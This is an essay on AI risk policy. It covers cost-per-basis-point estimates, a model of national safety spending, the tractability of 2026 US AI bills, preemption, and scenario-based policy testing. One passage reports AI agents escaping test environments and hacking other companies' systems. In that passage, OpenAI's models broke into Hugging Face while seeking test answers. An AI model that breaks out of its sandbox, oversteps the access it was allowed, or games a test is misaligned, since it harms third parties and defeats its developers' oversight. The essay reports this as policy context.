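An effort's cost divided by its leverage is the price per unit of risk removed. Funders often use a unit of 0.01 percentage points, called a basis point. If each hypothetical project cost $3 million, removing one basis point of risk would cost $10 million through the disclosure law, $4 million through treaty preparation and about $4.5 million through the chip control.

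Few people have published such an estimate for a real political effort. Eric Neyman did in October 2025, when Alex Bores announced a run for Congress. Bores was the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, a state bill requiring frontier developers to have safety plans and report incidents. *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (Neyman, 2025) first estimates the cost of improving Bores's chances. Neyman estimated a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose the primary by fewer than 1,000 votes, and guessed that $300 of advertising would win one more vote. At that rate, $300,000 would win 1,000 votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, or about $190,000 per point. Neyman thought money given on the first day was worth 2.5 times as much, since a strong start attracts endorsements. After slightly discounting the donations' value in case they provoked opponents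 into spending more, he arrived at $85,000 per point.

Then he estimated how much a victory would reduce existential risk. He guessed that wise decisions by the US government, compared with unwise ones, would lower the risk by 5 percentage points. He assumed that Congress accounts for 10% of the government's importance and that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI, then doubled the result to include other ways Bores might gain influence, such as a later cabinet post. Multiplying 5% × 10% × 2% × 2 gives 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. At $8.5 million for a whole victory, that is about $4.3 million per basis point of risk reduction.

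Michael Dickens's *Epistemic Spot Check* (2025) checks the electoral half of the estimate. It keeps Neyman's structure but replaces most of the single figures with ranges. Neyman's 50% confidence interval for the cost of one point ran from $40,000 to $170,000. Dickens's runs from $36,000 to $380,000, mostly because the cost of changing a vote is so uncertain. Dickens did not check the step from winning a seat to lowering the risk, which he left for "another day", although that step has the least evidence behind it.

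Bores lost in June 2026, by about 5,000 votes according to The Information. The loss is weak evidence against Neyman, who had given him only a 20% chance. The campaign spending is more informative. AI safety groups spent $19 million supporting Bores and a rival group spent $8 million against him, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. At $85,000 per point, $19 million would have bought more than 200 points, so Neyman's price could only have applied to a small amount of early money.

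The winner, Micah Lasher, then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda. If he does, electing Bores would have changed Congress less than Neyman supposed. But Neyman had also counted on Bores's technical knowledge and his willingness to put AI first, which Lasher's pledge may not replace.

Whether $4.3 million per basis point is cheap depends on the alternatives. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026), written some years before it was posted, collects earlier suggestions about what a basis point is worth, which range from $100 million to more than $70 billion. Sempere thinks people have confused what something is worth with what they should pay for it. A donor who values a basis point at $1 billion should still refuse to pay that much if another project can deliver one for $10 million.

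Sempere suggests a lower bar of about $5.4 million, the price at which existing funders could remove all existential risk by spending all their money. Neyman's estimate is just under it. But such figures are very uncertain, as Sempere's estimate for the AI safety research community shows. He guessed the community's size, salaries and average career length, and supposed that it had so far reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. This gave a cost of between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point, a range of almost 700 times.

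### Jones's model of what a country should spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita. Jones, an economist at Stanford, also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during Covid-19, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%, though he grants there is little sense that this was the right amount.

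In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for ten years, and then faces a single risk of extinction. They choose safety spending x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is the wellbeing from consumption, δ(x) is the extinction risk left after the spending, V is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β is a discount for time. Spending more on safety leaves less to consume now but raises the chance of reaching V. The best amount is where the last dollar does equal good either way.

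Jones assumes that the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the best amount to 8.3% of GDP. These results give no weight to future generations. If the country also values as many future people as are alive today, the best amount rises to 29.5%.

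Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from a range of 0% to 2% and varying most of the other assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

The zeros come from a simple condition. Spending nothing is best when the following product is below 1:

(share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate) × (years of spending) × (what people would pay to remove that risk, in years of GDP)

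The main case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending is only a fifth as effective, the product is 0.6 and the country should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

Jones's recommendation depends heavily on how much spending reduces the risk, and he had no data on that. The 8.1% is an average over ranges he chose. His model supports the conditional claim that if the risk is around 1% and spending can reduce it, a country should spend far more than almost any government has considered. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special concern for the far future, already justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes. A legislator couldn't use either argument to decide which policy to choose. The "safety" spending in Jones's model could go to laboratory research, inspectors'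 salaries or anything else that lowers the risk.

Jones and Neyman also assume very different prices for reducing risk. In Jones's main case, spending a year of American GDP, roughly $29 trillion, removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is more than $1 trillion per basis point. Neyman's price is over 200,000 times lower. Some of this gap is reasonable, because Neyman was pricing the first dollars of what he thought was an unusually good opportunity, while Jones was pricing a national effort. But if Neyman's price held at scale, removing a 1% risk entirely would cost about $430 million, which is hard to believe. The price of a serious government program could be almost anywhere between Jones's and Neyman's.

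### Where the estimates fail

The second half of Neyman's estimate multiplies four guesses, so their errors can compound. Suppose each guess is probably within a factor of three of the truth. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the product is probably within a factor of about nine, which would put his estimated cost anywhere from $0.5 million to $38 million per basis point. If the same optimism affected all four guesses, the errors wouldn't cancel, and the product could be wrong by a factor of 81.

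Rare outcomes make this worse. Jakob notes that most of an expected value can come from scenarios with a 1–5% probability and a hundred times the usual impact, which also have the least data. The estimate for treaty preparation in the worked example has the same weakness, because all of the value comes from a 1-in-100 chance that the preparation makes the difference.

Estimating policies one at a time also gives misleading results when their effects depend on each other. Suppose an incident-reporting law alone would cut risk by 0.01 points, and so would hiring more government analysts, but together they would cut it by 0.06 because the analysts would have reports to read. Separate estimates add up to only 0.02, which makes both policies look less useful than they are. If each estimate assumes the other policy is already in place, each policy appears to cut risk by 0.05, and the total of 0.10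 is too high. Researchers would do better to estimate the effect of the whole package and then ask which part is missing.

Organizations can overcount in the same way when they share a success. If a law needs a sponsor, a research group and a coalition of advocates, each can truthfully say that the law would have failed without them. Adding up their claims counts the benefit three times. Economists sometimes divide credit with Shapley values, which average what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could have joined. Here each would get a third. Calculating Shapley values for existential risk would require knowing what happens in many alternative worlds. As a rough substitute, Sempere suggests reducing each estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps that success required. For a group deciding whether to join when the others have already committed, though,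 the full counterfactual effect is still the right number.

Experts' estimates of the baseline risk differ many times over, but this disagreement affects some decisions more than others. If the true baseline in the worked example were 0.5% instead of 5%, and each policy removed the same share of it, every project's leverage would be ten times lower and their ranking would stay the same. The legislator would have reason to reconsider working on AI at all, but not to choose a different AI project. The ranking can change if people also disagree about where the danger comes from. Someone who mainly fears that an American president will use AI to seize power will expect much less benefit from controls on chip sales to China than someone who mainly fears a Chinese lead in AI.

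### Stated and unstated guesses

One response to errors this large is to rely on experienced people's judgment instead of numbers. 80,000 Hours lists political advocacy among the efforts hardest to cost, because circumstances keep changing, and warns that an incomplete model can lead to a worse decision than common sense would. Precise figures can also make readers more confident than the evidence justifies. Someone who sees 0.0075 next to 0.003 may remember which project ranked higher and forget that the inputs were guesses.

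The usual reply is that a decision made without numbers still depends on the same guesses. If the other figures are right, a legislator who picks the disclosure law over treaty preparation has in effect judged that the preparation would raise the chance of a treaty by less than 0.4 points. Leaving that judgment unstated makes it harder for colleagues to challenge but no more reliable. Sempere observes that grant evaluators mostly rely on expert intuition, which contains an implicit threshold for funding. He also distrusts scoring by checklist, because a project with twice the score may not be twice as valuable.

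This reply shows that intuition has the same problems, but not that explicit estimates lead to better choices. An experienced committee staffer may sense that a bill will fail, based on cues that would never be entered in a spreadsheet. But the staffer can express that sense as a lower chance of adoption, and the legislator can then see whether it changes the ranking.

In the worked example, cutting the disclosure law's chance of being in force from 60% to 40% doesn't change the ranking, because the law was already last. The chip control deserves more attention, because a small drop in the chance that it helps would change its estimated effect from beneficial to harmful. Before choosing, the legislator would do better to spend a month studying whether past controls slowed rivals or pushed them to build their own chips than to spend it refining every number in the table.

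## What decides whether a proposal is adopted

Tractability, the first number in the leverage formula, is the rise in the chance of adoption. Nobody can measure it directly, so people usually estimate it by asking whether an official already has the legal power to act, who would sponsor the measure, what it would cost companies, who would organize against it, whether voters care, and whether the timing is right.

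### Judging tractability

Legal authority has the most effect on how quickly a proposal is adopted. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department filed a rule requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Congress did not have to vote because it had already given the department power over exports. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

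The department had stretched that power further in June, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Earlier controls had covered a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls controlling the model itself novel. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether the order fitted the legal meaning of an export. The order was much easier to issue than to keep in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) records that the department withdrew it after 18 days, and the legal doubts may or may not have hastened the withdrawal.

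When no official has the power to act, a proposal needs a legislator who wants the law enough to spend time on it. Sponsors from both parties help, but a concession to one side can create opponents on the other. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had long wanted federal law to override state AI laws, and Trahan wanted stronger oversight of AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described the draft as the best chance yet for significant federal action. But industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it, and the research institute LawAI called it a true compromise in the sense that everyone hated it.

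The best evidence on how cost to industry affects adoption comes from the states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compared six state bills with European and voluntary rules. It found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's S.B. 1047 in 2024 and signed the much less demanding S.B. 53 a year later. Legislators removed mandatory outside audits from the final versions of both S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Illinois then passed a law requiring them, so a provision's failure one year is weak evidence that it will fail the next.

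This record suggests that a law requiring companies to do what they already do is easy to pass but has little counterfactual effect, at least until a company wants to stop. A legislator who weakens a bill to improve its chance of adoption may therefore reduce its counterfactual effect, which is also part of the leverage formula.

Public support is harder to interpret. Alex Bores probably didn't lose his primary because of his AI agenda, since the winner pledged to pursue it too. This kind of support makes a bill safe to vote for, but it gives party leaders little reason to schedule the vote unless they expect AI to decide elections.

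### Policy windows and the incidents of 2026

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in the 1980s why a proposal can stall for years and then advance within weeks. In his account, three things develop largely independently: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists work out, and the politics, which includes the public mood and who holds office. A policy window opens when the three come together, often after a disaster or an election. It closes when attention shifts or officials feel they have dealt with the problem. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who keep a proposal ready and promote it when a window opens.

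Two developments in 2026 drew this kind of attention. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House briefly explored reviewing such models before release, but the order it issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while looking for the answers to a test.

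The main events in Congress ran as follows:

- **July 13:** The date on the draft of the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order it.
- **July 16 and 21:** Hugging Face discloses the break-in, and OpenAI then says that its models were involved.
- **July 23:** Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announce the Kill Switch Act. Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, a revised part of their June draft that covers safety plans, audits, incident reports and emergency orders.
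- **August 10:** House Democrats write to both companies and call for hearings, as Rozen (2026), in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, reports.
- **September 16:** Ten House members from both parties ask their leaders to act on these "warning shots".
- **November 19:** Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outline the SAFE AI Act, with similar duties for developers and more freedom for states.

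Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the SAFE AI Act was still an outline two weeks before this was written.

The incidents probably caused less of this activity than the dates suggest. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the Kill Switch draft came before either disclosure. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft. Only the SAFE AI outline clearly came afterward, and its sponsors might have written something like it anyway. But the incidents gave all these sponsors a better argument, which they used at once. When the FRONTIER Act came out, one of its backers was already citing that week's break-in.

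In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals were there, but the politics were not yet favorable. The White House still opposed heavy regulation, and House leaders controlled the calendar. Congress had plenty of draft bills but was short of floor time and agreement. The September letter, published in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), said that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills.

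Policy windows are still a reason to have a draft ready, and some people add that a frightened legislature without one may write a bad law. In an invented example, a bill has a 2% chance of passing in an ordinary year and a 20% chance in a year with a serious incident, and such incidents occur in three years out of ten. Its average chance is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4% a year. If the lack of a draft cuts the chance in an incident year to 5%, the average falls to 2.9%. Preparing a draft therefore adds 4.5 percentage points to the average, but someone who looked only at an ordinary year would see no benefit because the whole gain comes from incident years.

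### What became of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

Muehlhauser's April 2023 list gives a rough check on how far such proposals get. He warned that some of the proposals were more politically tractable than others and that none was detailed enough to carry out immediately. In the table, "adopted in part" means the federal government or a state has put some of the idea into law or practice. "Dropped" means the government tried the idea and gave it up.

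| Idea | Status in December 2026 | Closest measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control exports of frontier models | Dropped | The Trump administration chose not to enforce a 2025 rule on model weights, and ended its own order on two models after 18 days |
| Require security features on advanced chips | Proposed | The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips |
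| Track advanced chips and license large clusters | Adopted in part | Export licenses cover some chips and data centers abroad |
| Track and license frontier model development | Adopted in part | New York is registering large developers, but they need no license |
| Require strong information security | Adopted in part | State laws require some protection of model weights |
| Require testing, including independent evaluation | Adopted in part | Illinois requires outside audits; federal testing is voluntary |
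| Fund research on alignment (making AI pursue intended goals), interpretability (understanding its inner workings) and evaluation | Adopted in part | A $20 million federal allocation in 2023; the 2025 AI Action Plan calls for more but gives few details |
| Fund research on defensive information security | Adopted in part | General federal cyber research; the Action Plan also promotes secure-by-design AI |
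| Let companies cooperate on safety without antitrust risk | Proposed | Researchers have suggested a waiver; the FRONTIER Act has no such clause |
| Require incident reporting | Adopted in part | California and New York have passed requirements; federal bills would extend them nationally |
| Clarify developers' liability for harm | Proposed | Several state legislatures have considered changes; Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, which included small ones |
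| Create means of rapid shutdown for clusters and training runs | Proposed | The AI Kill Switch Act, which focuses on AI systems |

Of the twelve ideas, the government has adopted seven in part and none in full. It adopted one and later dropped it, and the other four remain proposals. Seven is a generous count, because four of those rows rest mostly on the same few state laws, and the row on cyber research includes money the government would have spent anyway. The adopted parts are also the milder ones, such as registration instead of licensing.

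Finding no full adoptions among twelve ideas does not show that adoption is nearly impossible. If each idea had an independent 15% chance of adoption, the chance of seeing none would still be about one in seven (0.85¹² ≈ 0.14). The ideas are also not independent, because laws tend to combine several of them. The FRONTIER Act alone has provisions on registration, security, audits and incident reports, so a single vote could change four rows of the table. A yearly adoption rate calculated from the table would not account for this.

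The table also doesn't show how much effort went into promoting each idea. An idea that failed after a large campaign was probably hard to pass, but one that nobody promoted might have been easy. The table doesn't show whether Muehlhauser's list had any effect either, since he said that none of the ideas were his own.

The economist Tyler Cowen's objections in 2023 fit later events fairly well. He could accept some of the listed proposals if regulators applied them liberally. But he thought security features on chips sounded like a surveillance society, and he opposed making suppliers of a general-purpose technology liable. He probably also opposed restricting access to models. Governments have since dropped these three ideas or left them as proposals, while measures whose burden depends on how strictly officials apply them have mostly advanced a little. One critic's reaction is thin evidence,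 but it may be useful to ask whether opponents object to a policy's strictness, which a sponsor can adjust, or to its whole purpose.

### The fight over preemption

Preemption means a federal law or measure overrides state laws on the same subject. It became the main bargaining point in Washington because the states had passed nearly all the binding rules on frontier AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump created a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that kept "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law with light requirements that would override existing and future state laws.

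The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their narrower July bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, laws protecting children, or rules on how people deploy and use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets. By contrast, the federal rules in the SAFE AI outline would be "a floor – not a ceiling", as Rep. Sara Jacobs put it in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

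Supporters of preemption argue that a company shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules for one model, and that risks to the whole country call for national rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) also presents a uniform standard as a way to protect American innovation. Another argument is tactical, that preemption is what many Republicans and companies want from a federal law, so a bill without it may have no chance of passing.

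Opponents of preemption reply that states act when Congress doesn't. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that supports stronger AI rules, said the June draft would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling, leaving states unable to respond to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption, ArcaMax reported. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If EPIC is right, only Congress can override those laws.

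Judging the FRONTIER Act requires comparing it with the state laws it would replace, which would otherwise stay in force. The act would add powers that a state can't easily match, including national emergency orders and continuous outside assessment of the largest developers. But it would also make protection depend more on one federal office, whose head could raise the thresholds for coverage by rule. States could not fill the resulting gap with similar duties, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules only against companies those rules covered. The trade should therefore appeal much more to someone who expects a capable and willing federal regulator than to someone who doubts that federal oversight will last, given how quickly Executive Order 14110 was revoked.

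Both sides have spent money on these disputes. In the Bores primary, AI safety groups outspent a rival group by more than two to one. Safety groups may target even a sponsor of safety legislation. Around the time of the June draft, ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Her next bill overrode fewer state laws than the draft, but the draft had so many critics that the advertisements may have made little difference. ARI still wanted critical changes to the new bill.

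Bores lost despite the larger sum spent supporting him, but the result of one election is a poor measure of political spending's influence. The rival group's spending against him may have discouraged other legislators from sponsoring AI bills, including some whose own races drew no spending, though such decisions rarely leave a record.

### Research without champions

Some advocates think AI governance has too few advocates relative to researchers. They estimate that the field employs at least three researchers for every advocate, which they say leaves good proposals with nobody to take them to decision-makers. For example, before a legislator could use a proposal to make AI developers carry insurance, someone would have to settle the minimum coverage, the deductible and the harms included.

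Drafting a bill can also expose problems that a general paper misses. Advocates who drafted one learned that the National Institute of Standards and Technology is not a regulator and did not want to enforce safety rules. They concluded that the Commerce Department needed a new office, and the FRONTIER Act would give the department a new under secretary for AI security.

The three-to-one figure is a rough count that depends on who counts as a researcher. Even if it is right, it doesn't mean the next advocate would achieve more than the next researcher. Advocacy does harm if the policy turns out to raise risk, and in 2021 Muehlhauser found few goals that people could agree were helpful. Dafoe would add that research trains the advisers whom officials later call.

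Events in 2026 weaken one part of the complaint. Dozens of bills had already passed committee, so another draft would have done little for Congress, although another person able to win floor time might have helped. Funders seem to see a need for such people. In July, Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced a US AI policy team that would include "policy entrepreneurs", Kingdon's term for people who do this work.

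### Present harms and later ones

People who might support AI rules also disagree about which harms deserve attention. Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who study the effects of current systems, argue that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harms that companies are causing now, such as discrimination, exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. They add that such talk can benefit the companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are and drawing attention away from the people responsible.

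One proposed answer, drawn from constitutional law, is that a proposal can be adopted when people agree on what to do, even if they disagree about why. This is called an incompletely theorized agreement, and it suits urgent shared problems where the deeper disagreement is unlikely to end soon. For example, countries adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without first agreeing on where rights come from. Similarly, someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about loss of control over AI could both support outside audits, or rules that stop companies from capturing their regulators.

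Two historical cases give this idea some support. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists who opposed missile defenses largely agreed on concrete goals, and they helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. A public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in 2003 left a caricature of their field and may have reduced their influence. But these cases are hand-picked, and the missile treaty also depended on two governments wanting it.

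The distraction argument is strongest where present harms and long-run risks compete for something scarce, such as floor time or a regulator's staff. It is weaker as a claim that long-run concerns have pushed present harms off the agenda. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (August 2026) listed bills on fraudulent advertising and digital impersonation, and states have introduced hundreds of AI bills on a wide range of subjects. The July break-ins involved both kinds of concern, since they harmed real companies and showed AI systems escaping their developers' controls.

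Preemption has tested the alliance between privacy advocates and AI safety groups, which have both fought it for different reasons. The FRONTIER Act could divide them, because it would keep most state laws on present harms but replace those on catastrophic risk. Safety groups would have to decide whether the federal audits are worth losing those state laws, and some already lean toward yes. Nat Purser of the AI auditing group AVERI, quoted by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and welcomed its narrower preemption.

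## Choosing policies when their effects may help or harm

A law can pass and stay in force but still leave people less safe. The uncertainty that troubled Muehlhauser, over whether a policy will help or harm, has several causes in AI policy. One is that people adapt to the policy. A country that can't buy advanced chips may learn to make them, and a company facing strict rules for released models may keep its best model in-house, where fewer outsiders can study it. Reducing one long-run risk can also increase another, since a government strong enough to stop a reckless developer has more power to abuse AI itself. And slowing a cautious company helps if it uses the time for safety research, but does harm if a careless rival uses the time to catch up.

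Learning whether a policy would help or harm before adopting it can greatly increase its expected benefit. In the earlier worked comparison, the invented chip control had an expected cut in risk of 0.095 points. If the legislator could first find out which effect it would have, and drop it if it was harmful, only the 55% chance of a 0.5-point cut would remain, for an expected cut of 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 points, almost three times as much. The extra 0.18 points is option value, the benefit of being able to act later, when more is known. But if the delay would destroy more than about 65% of the control's benefit, perhaps because the rival would have stockpiled chips by then, the legislator should act now on the 55% chance that the control helps.

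### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in disaster. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) proposes that anyone recommending a policy write a plausible scenario in which that policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether each company and government has a reason to act as the scenario requires.

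One of the group's examples is liability. In the story, a leading American company in 2027 is using an AI system to speed up its research fiftyfold without knowing whether the system is aligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company must choose between continuing, which may mean losing control of the system, and stopping, which gives up its lead. A liability law passed in 2026 might have prevented some careless product releases, but it does little to change this choice. The group accepts that liability looks better to someone who mainly fears misuse, because courts would probably still exist after an incident to enforce the law.

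The group's own plan also failed the test at one point. In its draft scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause before AI could outperform human programmers, but much of the technology for verifying such a pause didn't exist. The group added a crash program earlier in the scenario to build that technology, and changed its views about what governments should start on now.

A modest law usually won't change how such a story ends. For these laws, the group suggests finding a scenario in which the law does matter, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to change the original story to reach it. This is an informal way to estimate the last term of the leverage formula, the difference in risk with and without the policy.

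### Plans A to D

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a 2025 guest post on the group's blog, Nick Marsh applied the method to early US policy on AGI. The post sorts possible futures into four plans that the group had been using internally. The group changed the plans' labels in its next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026.

| Plan | Marsh's version | Version in *AI 2040* |
| --- | --- | --- |
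| A | The US and China agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance | The same, with superintelligence delayed until 2040 |
| B | The US government builds a lead of at least a year, spends it on alignment research, and sabotages uncooperative rivals | The US uses up some of its lead on safety and also tries to degrade Chinese AI |
| C | Companies race, but the leaders have some concern about alignment and hope to buy time for it | The US adds safeguards mild enough to keep it ahead of China |
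| D | Companies race, and the leader isn't concerned about alignment | Companies race, with no serious limits |
| S | – | Governments shut down frontier AI development |

Marsh considers Plan A by far the safest of the original four plans but the least likely, and Plans C and D the most likely. A good early policy should therefore make A or B more likely, or improve the outcome of whichever plan happens.

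Many policies pass this test under one plan and fail it under another. One example is making data centers secure enough to resist a foreign government's hackers. In Plan B, the American lead provides time for safety research, and this security protects the lead by keeping spies from stealing models. In Plan D, the same security hides a company's progress from outsiders, which makes a secret intelligence explosion more likely. It could also speed up the race, because companies have more reason to spend heavily on improving their models if they don't expect them to be stolen. Marsh put this policy on a list of five low-confidence ideas, along with preparing to sabotage rival data centers, a government "Manhattan Project" for AI, export controls on chips, and export controls on chipmaking equipment.

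Marsh was comfortable with only two specific proposals. One was a small joint committee of Congress, perhaps limited to two years, with a specialist staff and the power to subpoena AI companies. Better-informed legislators should help under any plan, and involving Congress makes it harder for a president to control the technology alone. The other was a chip policy that combined a registry of advanced AI chips and their owners with retrofit kits that would let a data center run approved models but not train new ones. Both measures would make a US–China agreement easier to check without limiting what American companies do today. They are also more urgent, because there are more chips to find each year.

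Even these proposals could do harm. In Plan B, a list of where a rival keeps its chips could also be used to choose targets. But a policy that looks bad in one unlikely scenario may still reduce risk on average, so requiring policies to look good in every scenario would rule out some useful ones. The scenarios also come from a group that expects superintelligence soon. The group warns that its best guess may still be unlikely, and that adding detail to a story can make it seem more probable than it is. One safeguard is to test policies against a wider range of futures. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) provides five scenarios for officials to use in this way.

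By July 2026 Kokotajlo was recommending considerably more than Marsh had. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he supports whistleblower protections, more AI experts in government, and limits on the share of compute that companies may use for research, such as 20%. He also wants the government to either enforce export controls or repeal them.

### Five tests for low-regret policy

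In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank known as IFP, responded in August with a report on what the government should do while the danger remains uncertain. It proposed five criteria for near-term measures:

1. They target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
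2. They slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. They don't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
5. They don't create a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse.

The third criterion is close to the usual meaning of a low-regret policy. An incident-reporting law does well on it, since reports of ordinary failures are useful even if no catastrophe was ever likely. A strict licensing system does badly, because most of its costs would be wasted if the risk turned out to be small. It might also fail the fifth criterion if officials used it to protect a few favored companies. IFP regards a ban on new data centers as a poorly reasoned response, because the ban would also prevent people from using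 AI to solve other problems.

IFP lists 23 measures that it says meet the criteria, some of which Marsh lists as doubtful. IFP wants tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection of model weights, because a longer American lead would give the government more time to manage the risks. Marsh worries that a longer lead could make an agreement with China less likely.

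The two lists differ partly because it can be unclear whether a low-regret policy would help or harm. IFP's third criterion covers a measure's downsides if the risk is small, but this uncertainty matters most when the risk is large. For example, IFP also recommends more electricity for AI and easier data center construction. These would bring economic benefits if AI turns out to be fairly ordinary, but if it is dangerous, they might bring the danger sooner. Muehlhauser turned against chip manufacturing subsidies for this reason. The fourth and fifth criteria guard against two ways a policy could backfire, but none of the five covers whether it would speed up a race.

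IFP doesn't recommend slowing AI research now. It suggests setting thresholds in advance for the riskiest kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and compute into safety work, stronger defenses or wider use of existing AI. This would let the government prepare to slow research before deciding whether to do so.

### Building capacity before regulating

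In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI base a strategy on this idea. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well later. They assume a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI at least as consequential as the agricultural or industrial revolution, will arrive within ten years, and deep uncertainty about what it will be able to do and how best to govern it. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the capacity to provide it takes years.

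If all four are true, a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will start hiring too late, and may then regulate harshly or incompetently. Winter and Bullock therefore recommend starting now on measures that place little burden on companies, including confidential reports to government, whistleblower protections, model evaluations, security standards, and hiring more experts than current rules require. The strategy is "radical" because they would spend almost without limit on these measures. They argue that even a 95% chance of wasting the money would be acceptable, given how valuable the measures could be in the other 5% of cases.

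That argument works only if we know whether the spending would help or harm. If the same spending also had a 5% chance of making the transition go worse, the stakes would count just as heavily against it. Winter and Bullock partly allow for this by limiting the argument to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm.

The four assumptions support building capacity, but someone could accept them all and still want strict rules now. The case for delaying such rules needs further premises, and Winter and Bullock offer two. They think that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run and that governments are bad at predicting technology. For instance, Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and personal computers soon made most of that law obsolete.

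Winter and Bullock's AI example is California's vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. But the example is mainly evidence against writing a fixed number into a statute. Winter and Bullock recommend letting an agency update such definitions, and a strict licensing law could also allow this.

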